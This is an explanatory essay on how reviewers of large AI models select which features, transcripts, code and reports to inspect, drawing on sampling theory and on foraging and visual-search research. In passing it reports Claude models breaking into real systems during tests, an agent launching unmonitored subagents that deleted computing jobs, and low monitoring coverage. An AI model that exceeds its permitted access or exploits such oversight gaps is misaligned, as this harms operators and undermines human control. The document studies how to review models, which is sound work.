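# How human reviewers of large AI models choose what to inspect

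## What there is to review in a large model, and why reviewers must select

Human reviewers of a large AI model look for faults in the model and in what surrounds it, such as dangerous behaviour, errors in code, and conclusions in a safety report that rest on too little evidence. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text how to continue a text and can now also carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers design only the training process, not the behaviour that results, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out. People therefore have to inspect the model after training, and there is far more to inspect than they can read.

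Reviewers look at the model's internal parts, the transcripts of what it did, the code around it (much of which a model may have written), and the reports people write about it. One release usually calls for several of these. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic drew on monitoring during training, transcript reviews, external testing and research on the model's internals, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

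### Neurons, features and attribution scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Successive layers of small computing units, called neurons, do arithmetic on these numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input.

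Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property that Sharkey and colleagues call polysemanticity. A reviewer therefore cannot go through the neurons one by one and match each to a single idea. A common explanation for polysemanticity is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

Researchers therefore work with features, patterns of activity inside a model that they treat as single units and try to match to concepts. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to turn the activity at some point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature and nearly all zero, and to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training penalises it for rebuilding badly and for using too many features at once, and a researcher sets the balance between the two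 penalties. To guess what a feature stands for, people usually read its top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset that activate it most strongly.

An attribution score answers a different question. It estimates how much one part of a model, or of its input, contributed to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute it for each connection between two features as

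contribution = activation of the source feature × strength of the connection

and the contributions that arrive at a feature add up to its own activity, before a threshold decides whether it becomes active at all. Take a feature with activation 10 and a connection of strength 0.01: it contributes 0.1. Another with activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1, ten times as much. The loudest feature and the most influential feature can thus be different features, and a reviewer who sorts by one number will open different items from a reviewer who sorts by the other.

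In one worked example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete an acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. It answers "DAG". The attribution graph, a map of features joined by scored connections, runs from the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features for the first letter of each word, to a feature for saying "DAG". The word National contributes little to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by influencing where the model directs its attention (the mechanism that moves information from one place in the text to another), which the scores do not measure. A low score may therefore mean that a part did little, or that it had an effect that the method does not measure.

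Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old and fairly small model, the same researchers extracted sets of between 300,000 and 30 million features. They used a network similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained to reproduce the output of blocks of neurons. Only about a hundred features are active at any one token, but a short prompt can produce millions of connections among them. Software then prunes the graph of these connections, typically removing nine in ten nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

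The range from 300,000 to 30 million features comes from a single model. The number of features depends on how many the researchers chose to extract. Someone who has inspected a thousand features has seen 0.33% of the smallest set and 0.0033% of the largest, but neither percentage measures how much of the model they have inspected.

### Transcripts, code and reports

A transcript is the full record of a model's conversation or task, including its tool use and any visible reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. To look for further cases, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from training, testing and the logs of subordinate agents. Software scanned all of them for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million for Claude to read. Single transcripts can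 also be very long; the incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the most serious one contains 1,881 actions.

Reviewers also have code to inspect, both the code that surrounds the model and the code the model writes. The surrounding code includes the training tasks, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the logging that creates transcripts. A fault there can damage every other form of review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use only, that switched off both the blocking of harmful requests and the logging of flagged traffic, so the flagged chats never reached any reviewer. By August 2026, Claude was also writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early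 Signs* (2026), which leaves human reviewers checking code produced at a machine's pace.

Reviewers also have reports to read. A system card is a developer's published safety report on a model, and recent ones are as long as books. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has about 245 pages. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319, and the blogger thezvi admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping things at that length. Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers its models together, has 186 pages by thezvi's count in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has at least 210.

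### The hours available

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each transcript and works 2,000 hours a year, the 481 million transcripts would take 16 million hours, or about 8,000 years of one person's work. The 9.2 million that software passed on would still take about 150 years. Two minutes is also too short to read a long transcript closely. At twenty seconds an action, the transcript with 1,881 actions would take more than ten hours. Thirty million features at one minute each would take 250 working years, not including any study of how the features interact.

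A determined person can read all of the reports, which is impossible with transcripts and features. The four documents above total about 960 pages, or 32 hours of reading at two minutes a page, spread over just under five months. Some people do read them all, and those who select do so because they have other things to do.

In practice, experts read only a small share of the transcripts by hand. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had experts read hundreds. It also generated tens of thousands for targeted tests and used models to screen a much larger volume. The whole investigation took "many person-days of expert time". A shortage of expert time can also delay development. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the company paused its riskier training tasks in the summer of 2026, some stayed paused until people could review them by hand.

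Drawing a few hundred transcripts at random works well for finding common faults but usually misses rare ones. Several of the behaviours that worried Anthropic in the Mythos 5.1 card appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. If a fault appears in one transcript in 10,000, a random draw of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing an example. For a 95% chance, a reviewer needs about 30,000 transcripts. Reading them at two minutes each would take half a working year for a single type of fault, so reviewers look for a faster method.

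### Coverage and the two kinds of miss

A cue is an easily seen property of an item that a reviewer uses as a shortcut to decide whether to inspect it. Cues are useful because checking one takes much less work than checking the item. A cue is never the fault itself, so a web address, for example, can appear in a harmless transcript and be missing from an alarming one.

Coverage, the share of all items that a review has inspected, can be very low in places that matter. Commenting on Anthropic's August Risk Report, rud.is (2026) notes that the security incidents behind a worsened risk rating all happened in a part of the company's systems where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity.

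A miss is a fault that a review leaves unfound, and it comes about in one of two ways. Either nobody opened the item, or somebody opened it and did not see the fault. In symbols,

P(found) = P(opened) × P(seen, once opened)

A reviewer who reads a random 0.2% of the material and overlooks nothing in it will find, on average, one fault in 500. Even a reviewer who reads all of it will miss nine in ten faults if they notice only a tenth of what they see.

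Anthropic's incidents supply an example of each. The company's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out another set in which Claude also had internet access, and nobody opened those transcripts until August, when Anthropic came upon them while gathering files for an outside investigator and found a fourth incident, dating from January. Staff had studied the three incidents from the first search and concluded in July that they were closer to operational failures, since Claude kept writing that it was inside a simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, the company judged that the model had been explaining away strong evidence to the contrary, which was in the transcripts staff had already studied.

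The right remedy depends on this distinction. Reviewing more items, or choosing them by a different cue, helps with problems in unopened items but not with those missed because a reader is tired, hurried or too trusting. More time per item, better tools or a second reader can reduce these reading errors but won't reveal problems in items nobody opens. When hours are fixed, reviewers also have to choose between the two approaches, because spending longer on each transcript means reading fewer of them.

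A fault in material that reviewers never open is harder to learn about, because the review leaves no record of it. rud.is recounts a case from the same Risk Report in which a Claude agent started other agents that were not monitored at all. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how people found out.

### Families of cue

The cues that reviewers use to choose what to inspect fall into six broad families. The simplest is size, where the reviewer picks the strongest activation, the highest attribution score or the largest file. Software that prunes attribution graphs automates this cue by keeping the parts with the most influence on the output and dropping the rest. Another cue is change, where the reviewer picks whatever is newest or most altered. Researchers do this for a model's internal parts through model diffing, which means comparing two versions of a model to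 find what changed. Readers of system cards look for changes by eye. For example, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* says it will focus on what is new.

Position means where an item appears. Reviewers of a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) open the first file first, whether or not it contains the bug. Familiarity means how closely an item resembles a fault the reviewer already knows about. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan selected by familiarity. The known incidents had involved the internet, so the software searched for public IP addresses and web addresses.

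Reviewers tend to study what they can easily explain. They are more likely to choose a feature whose strongest examples all concern tax law than one whose examples have nothing visible in common, though the second may matter more. Similarly, when they review transcripts, they are drawn to the model's written reasoning because it is much easier to follow than the underlying activations.

Finally, reviewers can follow pointers from other people or from tools, such as a colleague's comment, a developer's note on where to look in their code change, or a classifier's flag. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic reviewed its unfiltered contractor chats again, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read the human side, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. A reviewer who follows a pointer lets its source choose what to inspect, so the review depends on the cues that source used and can miss the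 faults it overlooked.

In practice the families overlap. A list of features sorted by activation puts the strongest at the top, so a reviewer who opens the top item may be choosing it for its size or its position, and an onlooker cannot tell which. Anthropic's scan used familiarity to produce a pointer for its second stage. Researchers on the subject have to spend much of their effort separating these influences.

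### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many faults a cue should turn up if it is right a given share of the time, but finding out whether reviewers behave as assumed requires observing them.

Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause. Experimenters give comparable groups of reviewers the same material with one thing changed, such as the order of the files. They often plant faults in the material so that they know what reviewers should find. They can then count the faults reviewers missed and, if they also recorded what people looked at, tell whether a reviewer never opened the faulty item or opened it and overlooked the fault. The usual criticism is that these experiments are unrealistic, because the tasks are short and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, or just different.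 Annotation studies are narrower. Researchers ask people to describe parts of a model from selected examples, then test the descriptions on other inputs. This can show whether the examples represent the part fairly, but not whether misleading examples would have harmed a real review.

Records of real code review are realistic and plentiful, but they contain only the faults that somebody eventually found. If files near the top of a list collect more comments, those files may have needed more comments, or there may be a position effect, which is a difference in attention or in faults found caused by an item's place in the list. Surveys of developers can help explain such patterns, as far as developers know their own habits.

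Case reports from AI developers describe review at a scale that no university experiment can match. One good case is enough to prove that reviewers can miss problems in a particular way, but not to show how often they do, and the developer decides which cases to publish. The danger is selection bias, a wrong conclusion about the whole that arises because the inspected items differ from the rest. Audits, in which a second party rechecks the material or the first review, are the best chance of finding what nobody inspected, as long as the auditors do not choose items by the same cue as the first reviewers.

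## Theory: what a cue gains in speed and loses in accuracy

Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 features of a model to consider and time to inspect 200. Twenty of the 10,000 matter, because each is involved in some faulty behaviour. This example runs through the rest of the section, and all its numbers are invented.

If 20 of 10,000 features are relevant and a reviewer has time to inspect 200, choosing at random will turn up 0.4 relevant features on average, and about two times in three it will turn up none. A cue that flags 60% of the relevant features and 1.88% of the other 9,980 would give the reviewer a list of about 200, of which 12 are relevant. Finding 12 relevant features at random would take about 6,000 inspections, so the cue cuts the work by a factor of 30, even though 94% of the features it flags are false alarms.

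The reviewer misses the other eight relevant features. If the reviewer has time next month for another 200 inspections and sorts by the same cue, the same list comes up and the eight stay unseen. A different cue helps only to the extent that it misses different features. One that also flagged 60% of the relevant features, independently of the first, would flag 4.8 of the eight on average. One that measured nearly the same thing, such as activation strength on a slightly different set of texts, would flag almost none.

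### Bounded rationality and satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wrote that classical economic theory requires people to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know the outcome of each option, or at least the probability of each possible outcome. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. To apply the theory, a reviewer choosing 200 of 10,000 features would need to know beforehand the value of inspecting each one, which is close to having inspected them all.

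Simon proposed a model of rational choice that requires only the information and computing power people have, an idea now called bounded rationality. His main simplification was to give outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer of at least that much, without working out what later buyers might pay. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described the general method, which he called satisficing. The chooser has a standard for how good an option to look for and stops searching at the first option that meets it.

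Stopping early can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. But a chess player who has found one forced checkmate loses nothing by ignoring the others, while a reviewer who has found one fault still wants to find the rest. Stopping early therefore does more harm in a review than in most of Simon's examples. A reviewer can stop early within an item, by accepting the first explanation of a feature that fits its top examples, or across items, by stopping once there are enough findings to fill a report. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) measured this habit in machine-learning practitioners in *Interpretability Gone Bad*.

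When people satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough, their choice depends on the order in which they examine the options, which would not matter if they compared them all. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict this order. For reviewers, the cue largely determines it, and therefore which features they see before they are satisfied.

Simon also expected aspirations to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. In the example, only about one feature in 17 is relevant even on the flagged list, compared with one in 500 in a random draw. A reviewer who goes a long time without finding a relevant feature may start to count a quick look as an inspection.

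People can also replace a goal that is hard to measure with one that is easier to observe. Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, where two groups of managers agreed on the purpose of the recreation programme but disagreed over whether to spend on maintenance or play supervision. Neither group could measure how much an extra dollar served that purpose, so each relied on a nearer goal that it could observe. Similarly, a team asked to find what is dangerous in a model will struggle to measure its progress, but it can easily measure how much of a flagged list it has cleared, and can come to treat clearing the list as the job. Reviewers' training may then influence what they notice. When Simon and a colleague had executives read the same business case, those from sales and accounting mostly saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing mostly saw a problem of internal organisation.

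### Information foraging

Simon explained why people stop. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, worked out where they should look and when they should move on, by treating a person in search of information like an animal in search of food. The quantity to maximise is the rate of gain:

R = U / (T<sub>s</sub> + T<sub>h</sub>)

where U is the value of what the forager collects, T<sub>s</sub> the time spent searching and T<sub>h</sub> the time spent handling what turns up.

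Their test case was Scatter/Gather, a browser for collections too large to read, including one with over a million documents. It sorted a collection into clusters, ten for instance, and displayed some typical words and three representative titles for each. Relevant and irrelevant titles were mixed at random within a cluster, so a reader collected relevant ones at a steady rate until the cluster ran out. Pirolli and Card showed that if the software put the titles most likely to be relevant at the top, readers would collect quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and at some point would do better to leave. According to a theorem by the biologist Eric Charnov, that point comes when the current rate of gain has dropped to the long-run average for the whole environment, including time spent travelling between sources. Readers should therefore leave any single source sooner when the surroundings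 are richer.

Suppose the reviewer in the example sorts the flagged list by the strength of the cue, and 10 of the 12 relevant features fall in the top 100. At half an hour per feature, the reviewer finds a relevant feature every five hours in the top half of the list and every 25 hours in the bottom half. If the reviewer could find a fault every ten hours by reading the model's transcripts, a good forager would stop halfway down the list and switch to transcripts. This uses the time efficiently, but it leaves ten relevant features unopened, compared with eight if the reviewer finished the list.

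Pirolli and Card took a stricter rule from the theory of what animals choose to eat. A forager should rank types of item by profitability, meaning expected gain per unit of handling time, and include a lower type only if its profitability is at least the average rate of gain from the types above it. The forager should take either every item it meets of that lower type or none, however common the type is. They illustrate this with junk mail, which a person with better things to read should ignore no matter how much arrives. In the example, 6% of flagged features are relevant, compared with 0.08% of unflagged ones, a ratio of more than 70 to 1. An efficient reviewer would therefore open no unflagged features while flagged ones remain, even though 98% of the model's features are unflagged.

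Foragers can rarely see profitability directly, so they judge it from what Pirolli and Card call information scent. *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs* (Card, Pirolli and colleagues, 2001) defines scent as the imperfect perception of a source's value, the effort it requires or the path to it, based on cues close at hand, such as the words of a link. The researchers recorded people's clicks, eye movements and spoken thoughts as they looked for things on the web, and found that scent strongly affected the path people took. The detailed analysis covers only four people on two tasks each. The timings in the Scatter/Gather work also came from four people, all Xerox researchers, including Pirolli and Card themselves. The theory describes what would be efficient better than it measures what people do, and its inventors did not claim that people reach the optimum.

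Foraging theory measures success by finds per hour, which suits a person for whom one relevant document is about as good as another. But someone reviewing a model for safety may care most about the one fault that is unlike all the others, and a strategy that maximises the rate of finds gives that fault no extra weight.

### Dividing 100 hours between breadth and depth

So far the reviewer has recognised every relevant feature on opening it. To drop that assumption, let the chance of seeing the fault after t minutes be

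P(seen) = 1 − exp(−t/30)

so that each further minute brings the same chance, roughly one in 30, of noticing a fault that the reviewer has not yet noticed. Half an hour gives 63% and an hour 86%. The reviewer has 100 hours, enough for 200 features at 30 minutes each, or for half as many at twice the length, or twice as many at half. Going down the ranked list, the first 100 features include 10 relevant ones, the first 200 include 12 and the first 400 include 14.

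| Features opened | Minutes each | Relevant ones opened | Chance of seeing the fault | Faults found | Found if faults are quicker to see (5 in place of 30) | Found with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 86% | 8.6 | 10.0 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 30 | 12 | 63% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 15 | 14 | 39% | 5.5 | 13.3 | 0.31 |

With the original numbers, the reviewer does best by opening the fewest features and reading each one longest. Opening 400 features instead of 100 adds four relevant ones but cuts the chance of seeing what is wrong with any given one by more than half.

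This result depends on two assumptions, and changing either one reverses it. The first is that faults take a long time to see. If the 30 in the formula becomes 5, a quarter of an hour per feature is nearly always enough, and the reviewer should open 400 features. The second is that the cue ranks well, so the top of the list has a much higher share of relevant features than the rest. If features were chosen at random, all would be equally promising, and skimming many would be better than studying a few. A reviewer should therefore study a few features slowly only if they trust the ranking. The same reasoning limits how far to narrow the list, because spending two hours on each of 50 features would be better than one hour on each of 100 only if the top 50 included at least nine of the relevant ones.

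The table also leaves out the time a reviewer takes to open an item, load its examples and remember what they were looking for. This is called travel time in foraging theory, and it makes skimming less efficient. Under Charnov's rule, a reviewer looking at features in random order should leave each one after about 16 minutes if opening it takes five minutes, and after about 29 minutes if opening it takes 20.

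### Why rare faults are easier to overlook

The formula for P(seen) depends only on minutes, but experiments on visual search suggest that it should also depend on how often there is something to see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. When only 1% of the pictures did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool. The natural explanation for this "prevalence effect" is that people who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner. In the example, a reviewer whose time per item drifts from 30 minutes down to 15 notices 39% of the faults in the items they open instead of 63%, and finds 4.7 faults from the flagged list instead of 7.6.

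*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offers a less worrying explanation, that people often saw the tool just as they were pressing "absent". In a similar task, its first group showed the same effect, missing 10%, 19% and 31% of tools when 50%, 10% and 2% of pictures contained one. A second group could press a key to take back their previous answer. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, with no reliable effect of rarity. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would carry over to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, whereas their volunteers took less than three.

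Experts also seem to miss more targets in real work when the targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cases with cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but experts writing up mammograms are unlikely to have missed the cancers through slips of the finger.

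The figures get worse at still lower rates. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs drew on millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The relevant features in the example are about that rare, at 0.2%. A cue that raises their share to 6% may therefore both bring relevant features to the reviewer and keep the reviewer alert enough to recognise them. The second benefit is smaller if the faults are all different, because players adjusted to how often each particular item appeared. If a list of 200 contains 12 different faults, each kind appears only once.

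None of these studies involved inspecting a language model. People who review models seldom learn soon afterwards whether they were right, and that difference might matter a good deal. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that making targets less common raised misses when people got feedback after every trial. Without feedback, misses did not reliably change, and people raised more false alarms instead. But Cox compared targets on 80% and 20% of trials, so even the less common targets were far from rare. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, and their volunteers still missed 31% of targets when these appeared on 2% of trials. A lack of feedback therefore probably does little to prevent misses at the rates that concern a model reviewer.

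Cues can also do harm at this stage. Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas on an image. When it fails to mark a cancer, people reading the image are more likely to miss it than they would be without the software. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a short message beside the mammogram and tested it on students. The students still relied on it too much, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only to warn of a possible cancer. In the example, the reviewer is unlikely to open the eight relevant features that the cue does not flag, and may inspect any they do open less carefully because those features have no flag.

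Simple remedies have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that did not work, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. These failures suggest that extra time does not automatically lead to extra finds, which also counts against the time curve above. Becker and colleagues had more success with seeding. In a search for a letter T among Ls, they scattered 50 trials with a known target among 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards where the target had been. People then missed fewer of the real targets. When there were two possible targets, however, the benefit went mainly to the one that the experimenters planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted trials drew people's eyes towards things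 that looked like the planted target, and did not make them inspect more of the display. A team that seeds a model review with copies of last year's faults can therefore expect to improve mainly at finding those faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports that seeding did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which uses a second reader.

### What 200 inspections reveal about the other 9,800

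A list of the top k items by any cue gives no upper bound on how many relevant items lie below the cut. After inspecting the 200 flagged features and finding 12 faults, the reviewer still cannot tell from the list alone how many faults remain. The reviewer would find the same 12 whether the other 9,800 features included eight relevant ones or 800.

People often get round this by assuming, usually without saying so, that relevance falls steadily as the cue weakens. In the bottom half of the flagged list, 2% of the features are relevant, so on that assumption no more than about 2% of the unflagged features should be, which would still allow 196 relevant ones. The assumption also fails for the faults that worry people most, the ones that the cue does not respond to.

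A random sample gives a bound without any such assumption. Suppose the reviewer draws 100 of the 9,800 at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share q of the 9,800 were relevant, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once q exceeds 2.95%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the 9,800 are relevant. This requires that the reviewer recognizes every relevant item they open. If they recognize only 63% of them, the bound rises to 4.7%.

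Three per cent of 9,800 is about 290 features, so the guarantee is weak. The sample is even less useful for finding the eight, with only about an 8% chance of including any of them. But if the reviewer makes room for it by dropping the bottom half of the flagged list, the review finds only about 1.2 fewer faults on average, and it can rule out the cue having missed thousands of faults.

The reviewer can also combine the two sets of inspections into one estimate of the total, as long as they know the probability with which each item entered the review. The estimate is

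estimated total = Σ y<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>

summed over the inspected items, where y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if item i is relevant and 0 if not, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the reviewer would inspect it. This is inverse-probability weighting. An item that had one chance in 98 of selection stands for itself and for 97 others like it that the draw passed over.

Suppose the reviewer opens all 200 flagged features, so that p = 1 for each, and a random sample of 100 of the 9,800 others, so that p = 1/98 for each. The flagged features contribute 12 to the estimate. The sample includes 0.082 relevant features on average, each with a weight of 98, so it contributes 8 on average. Over many repetitions, the estimate would therefore average 20, the correct total. In 92% of repetitions, the sample includes no relevant features and the estimate is 12. In most of the others, it includes one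 and the estimate is 110. The method is unbiased but very noisy when relevant features are this rare.

The estimator fails if some p<sub>i</sub> is zero. An item with a nonzero p<sub>i</sub> contributes p<sub>i</sub> × y<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> on average, so the estimated total is correct on average when every item has some chance of selection. An item with no chance of selection never contributes anything, and reweighting the other items can't correct for the omission. A reviewer who opens only flagged features estimates the total at 12 every time, so variation between estimates can't reveal the error. The all-or-nothing diet that is optimal in foraging theory sets p<sub>i</sub> to zero for 98% of the model.

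The probabilities can differ, as long as each is known and above zero. A reviewer can give a one in ten chance to features that the cue nearly flagged and a one in 200 chance to the rest. Researchers can use the same method, called importance sampling, to choose the inputs on which they judge a neuron. But very small probabilities produce very large weights, so a single find can change the estimate substantially.

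### The case for simple cues

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that a simple cue can often be more accurate than a fuller analysis, as well as faster. Their best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to decide which of two cities is larger first checks the most reliable cue, such as whether either city is a national capital. If that cue separates the two, they choose and stop; if not, they check the next cue. *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999) compared the rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on twenty real prediction problems. Regression fitted the cases it had learned from slightly better, but take-the-best predicted new cases slightly better and used about a third as many cues.

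The explanation is statistical. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from using a rule too crude to describe the world, and variance is the error from fitting a rule to chance features of a small sample. A method that weighs ten cues has less bias than a method that uses one, but it has to estimate ten weights, and with few cases it estimates them badly. Reviewers of AI models usually have few cases. If they know of 20 faults and a cue flagged 12 of them, they can estimate the cue's hit rate only as 60%, give or take about 21 percentage points. A formula that combines ten such estimates can easily do worse than the best cue alone.

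Fuller analysis also takes more of the reviewer's time. Suppose a more careful method would put 16 of the 20 relevant features on a list of 200, but takes the reviewer 20 seconds for each of the 10,000 features. That uses 56 of the 100 hours. The remaining 44 allow 13 minutes for each feature on the list, and the reviewer finds 5.7 faults, fewer than the 7.6 found with the crude cue. If the method took a minute per feature, making the list would take 167 hours, more than the 100 available.

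Simon observed in his Nobel lecture that managers can find either the best answer for a simplified world or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one, and that neither approach "in general, dominates the other". According to defenders of heuristics, simple cues do well when known cases are few and noisy, when one cue is much more informative than the rest or the cues carry largely the same information, and when new cases resemble the old ones. The first condition nearly always holds for model faults, but the last is doubtful because each new model is trained differently and may go wrong in new ways.

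Another advantage of Gigerenzer's tests was that the researchers knew the population of every city, so they could tell a bad rule from a good one. A reviewer knows whether a feature matters only if somebody has opened it. From the flagged list, they can calculate that 6% of the flags were right, but not that the cue caught 60% of the features that mattered, because that requires knowing about the eight it missed.

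## Experiments with practitioners who inspect models through explanation tools

Experimenters have studied how people inspect models by planting faults in small models, or in their data, and watching people look for them. Most of these experiments involve explanation tools, software that summarises what a model relies on, often in a chart that ranks the model's inputs by influence. In this research, "features" means these inputs, such as a person's age or occupation, not patterns of activity inside a language model.

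### Faster answers, fewer of them correct

In their 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues recruited 119 people who had worked with machine learning for a little over three years on average. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant studied a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted one fault by changing the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners. They also kept an existing fault, two columns that recorded the same facts about education.

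The participants worked in five groups. The control group had the model and a notebook for running code, and had to make any charts themselves. Two groups had ready-made static charts. One group's charts came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input and is therefore easy to draw. The other's came from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complex model. The last two groups had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which also let them filter the data or edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

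Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which input they would remove if they had to, why the model had misjudged a certain person, and what change would reverse a prediction. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct. One wrong option would seem right to someone who had only glanced at the charts, another matched common beliefs about income, and the third had nothing to support it.

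| | No tool | Static charts (GAM) | Static charts (SHAP) | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Reported effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People with static charts took about a fifth as long as the control group, and tool users as a whole scored 17 percentage points lower than that group. The groups with interactive tools finished just as quickly as those with static charts, scored no better and reported more effort, although the researchers had expected these tools to make people slow down and explore. One participant found the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

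The tool users did only slightly better than someone picking options at random. Based on the published totals, 42% of their answers were correct, 43% were plausible but wrong, and 15% were wrong and implausible, while random picking would give 40%, 40% and 20%. The control group's figures were 59%, 35% and 6%.

After subtracting the correct answers expected from guessing, the control group did better than the tool users, both in total and per minute. A guesser would get two of the five answers right in a few seconds. Beyond those two, the control group gained about one correct answer in 20 minutes, and tool users gained about an eighth of one in four minutes. Without this correction, tool users score higher on the foraging measure of finds per hour, with a correct answer every two minutes compared with every six or seven for the control group.

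### Whether satisficing explains the result

Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing, because a ready-made chart gives people a good-enough answer almost immediately. People with static charts opened half as many hints as the control group and believed they could understand everything very quickly. People without a tool had to find or write code before they had much to look at, and they read the documentation far more often.

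The interactive groups found the work hard and still answered fast, which the researchers attribute to frustration. Satisficing describes this behavior less well, because someone who gives up on a dashboard and guesses has not really found an answer that seems good enough.

Other explanations are possible. The control group spent some of its extra 15 minutes writing code to answer questions about the data, which may teach a person more than looking at a chart for the same time. The questions may also have put tool users at a disadvantage. One wrong option was meant to catch people who had skimmed the charts, and for at least one question the control group saw the chart only if they opened a hint. Everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so hurrying did not reduce their payment.

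Implausible answers made up 15% of tool users' answers, compared with 6% in the control group, while the share of plausible wrong answers rose only from 35% to 43%. This also casts doubt on the idea that people settled for whatever seemed plausible, because implausible answers should then have stayed rare. Some tool users may not have tried very hard. An experiment that gave every group the same fixed time would help to separate these explanations.

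Prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not predict who would satisfice, although people who had spent more hours with such tools accepted the chart-based wrong answer slightly less often. Incentives may matter more than experience. Kaur and colleagues cite a maze-solving study in which Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the pay and the difficulty of the explanations and found less over-reliance on AI.

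### Looking at a fault and explaining it away

*Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, looked more closely at how people miss visible problems. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company used either GAM or SHAP charts to explore a version of the same income data that contained six kinds of problem practitioners had described in interviews. The researchers asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

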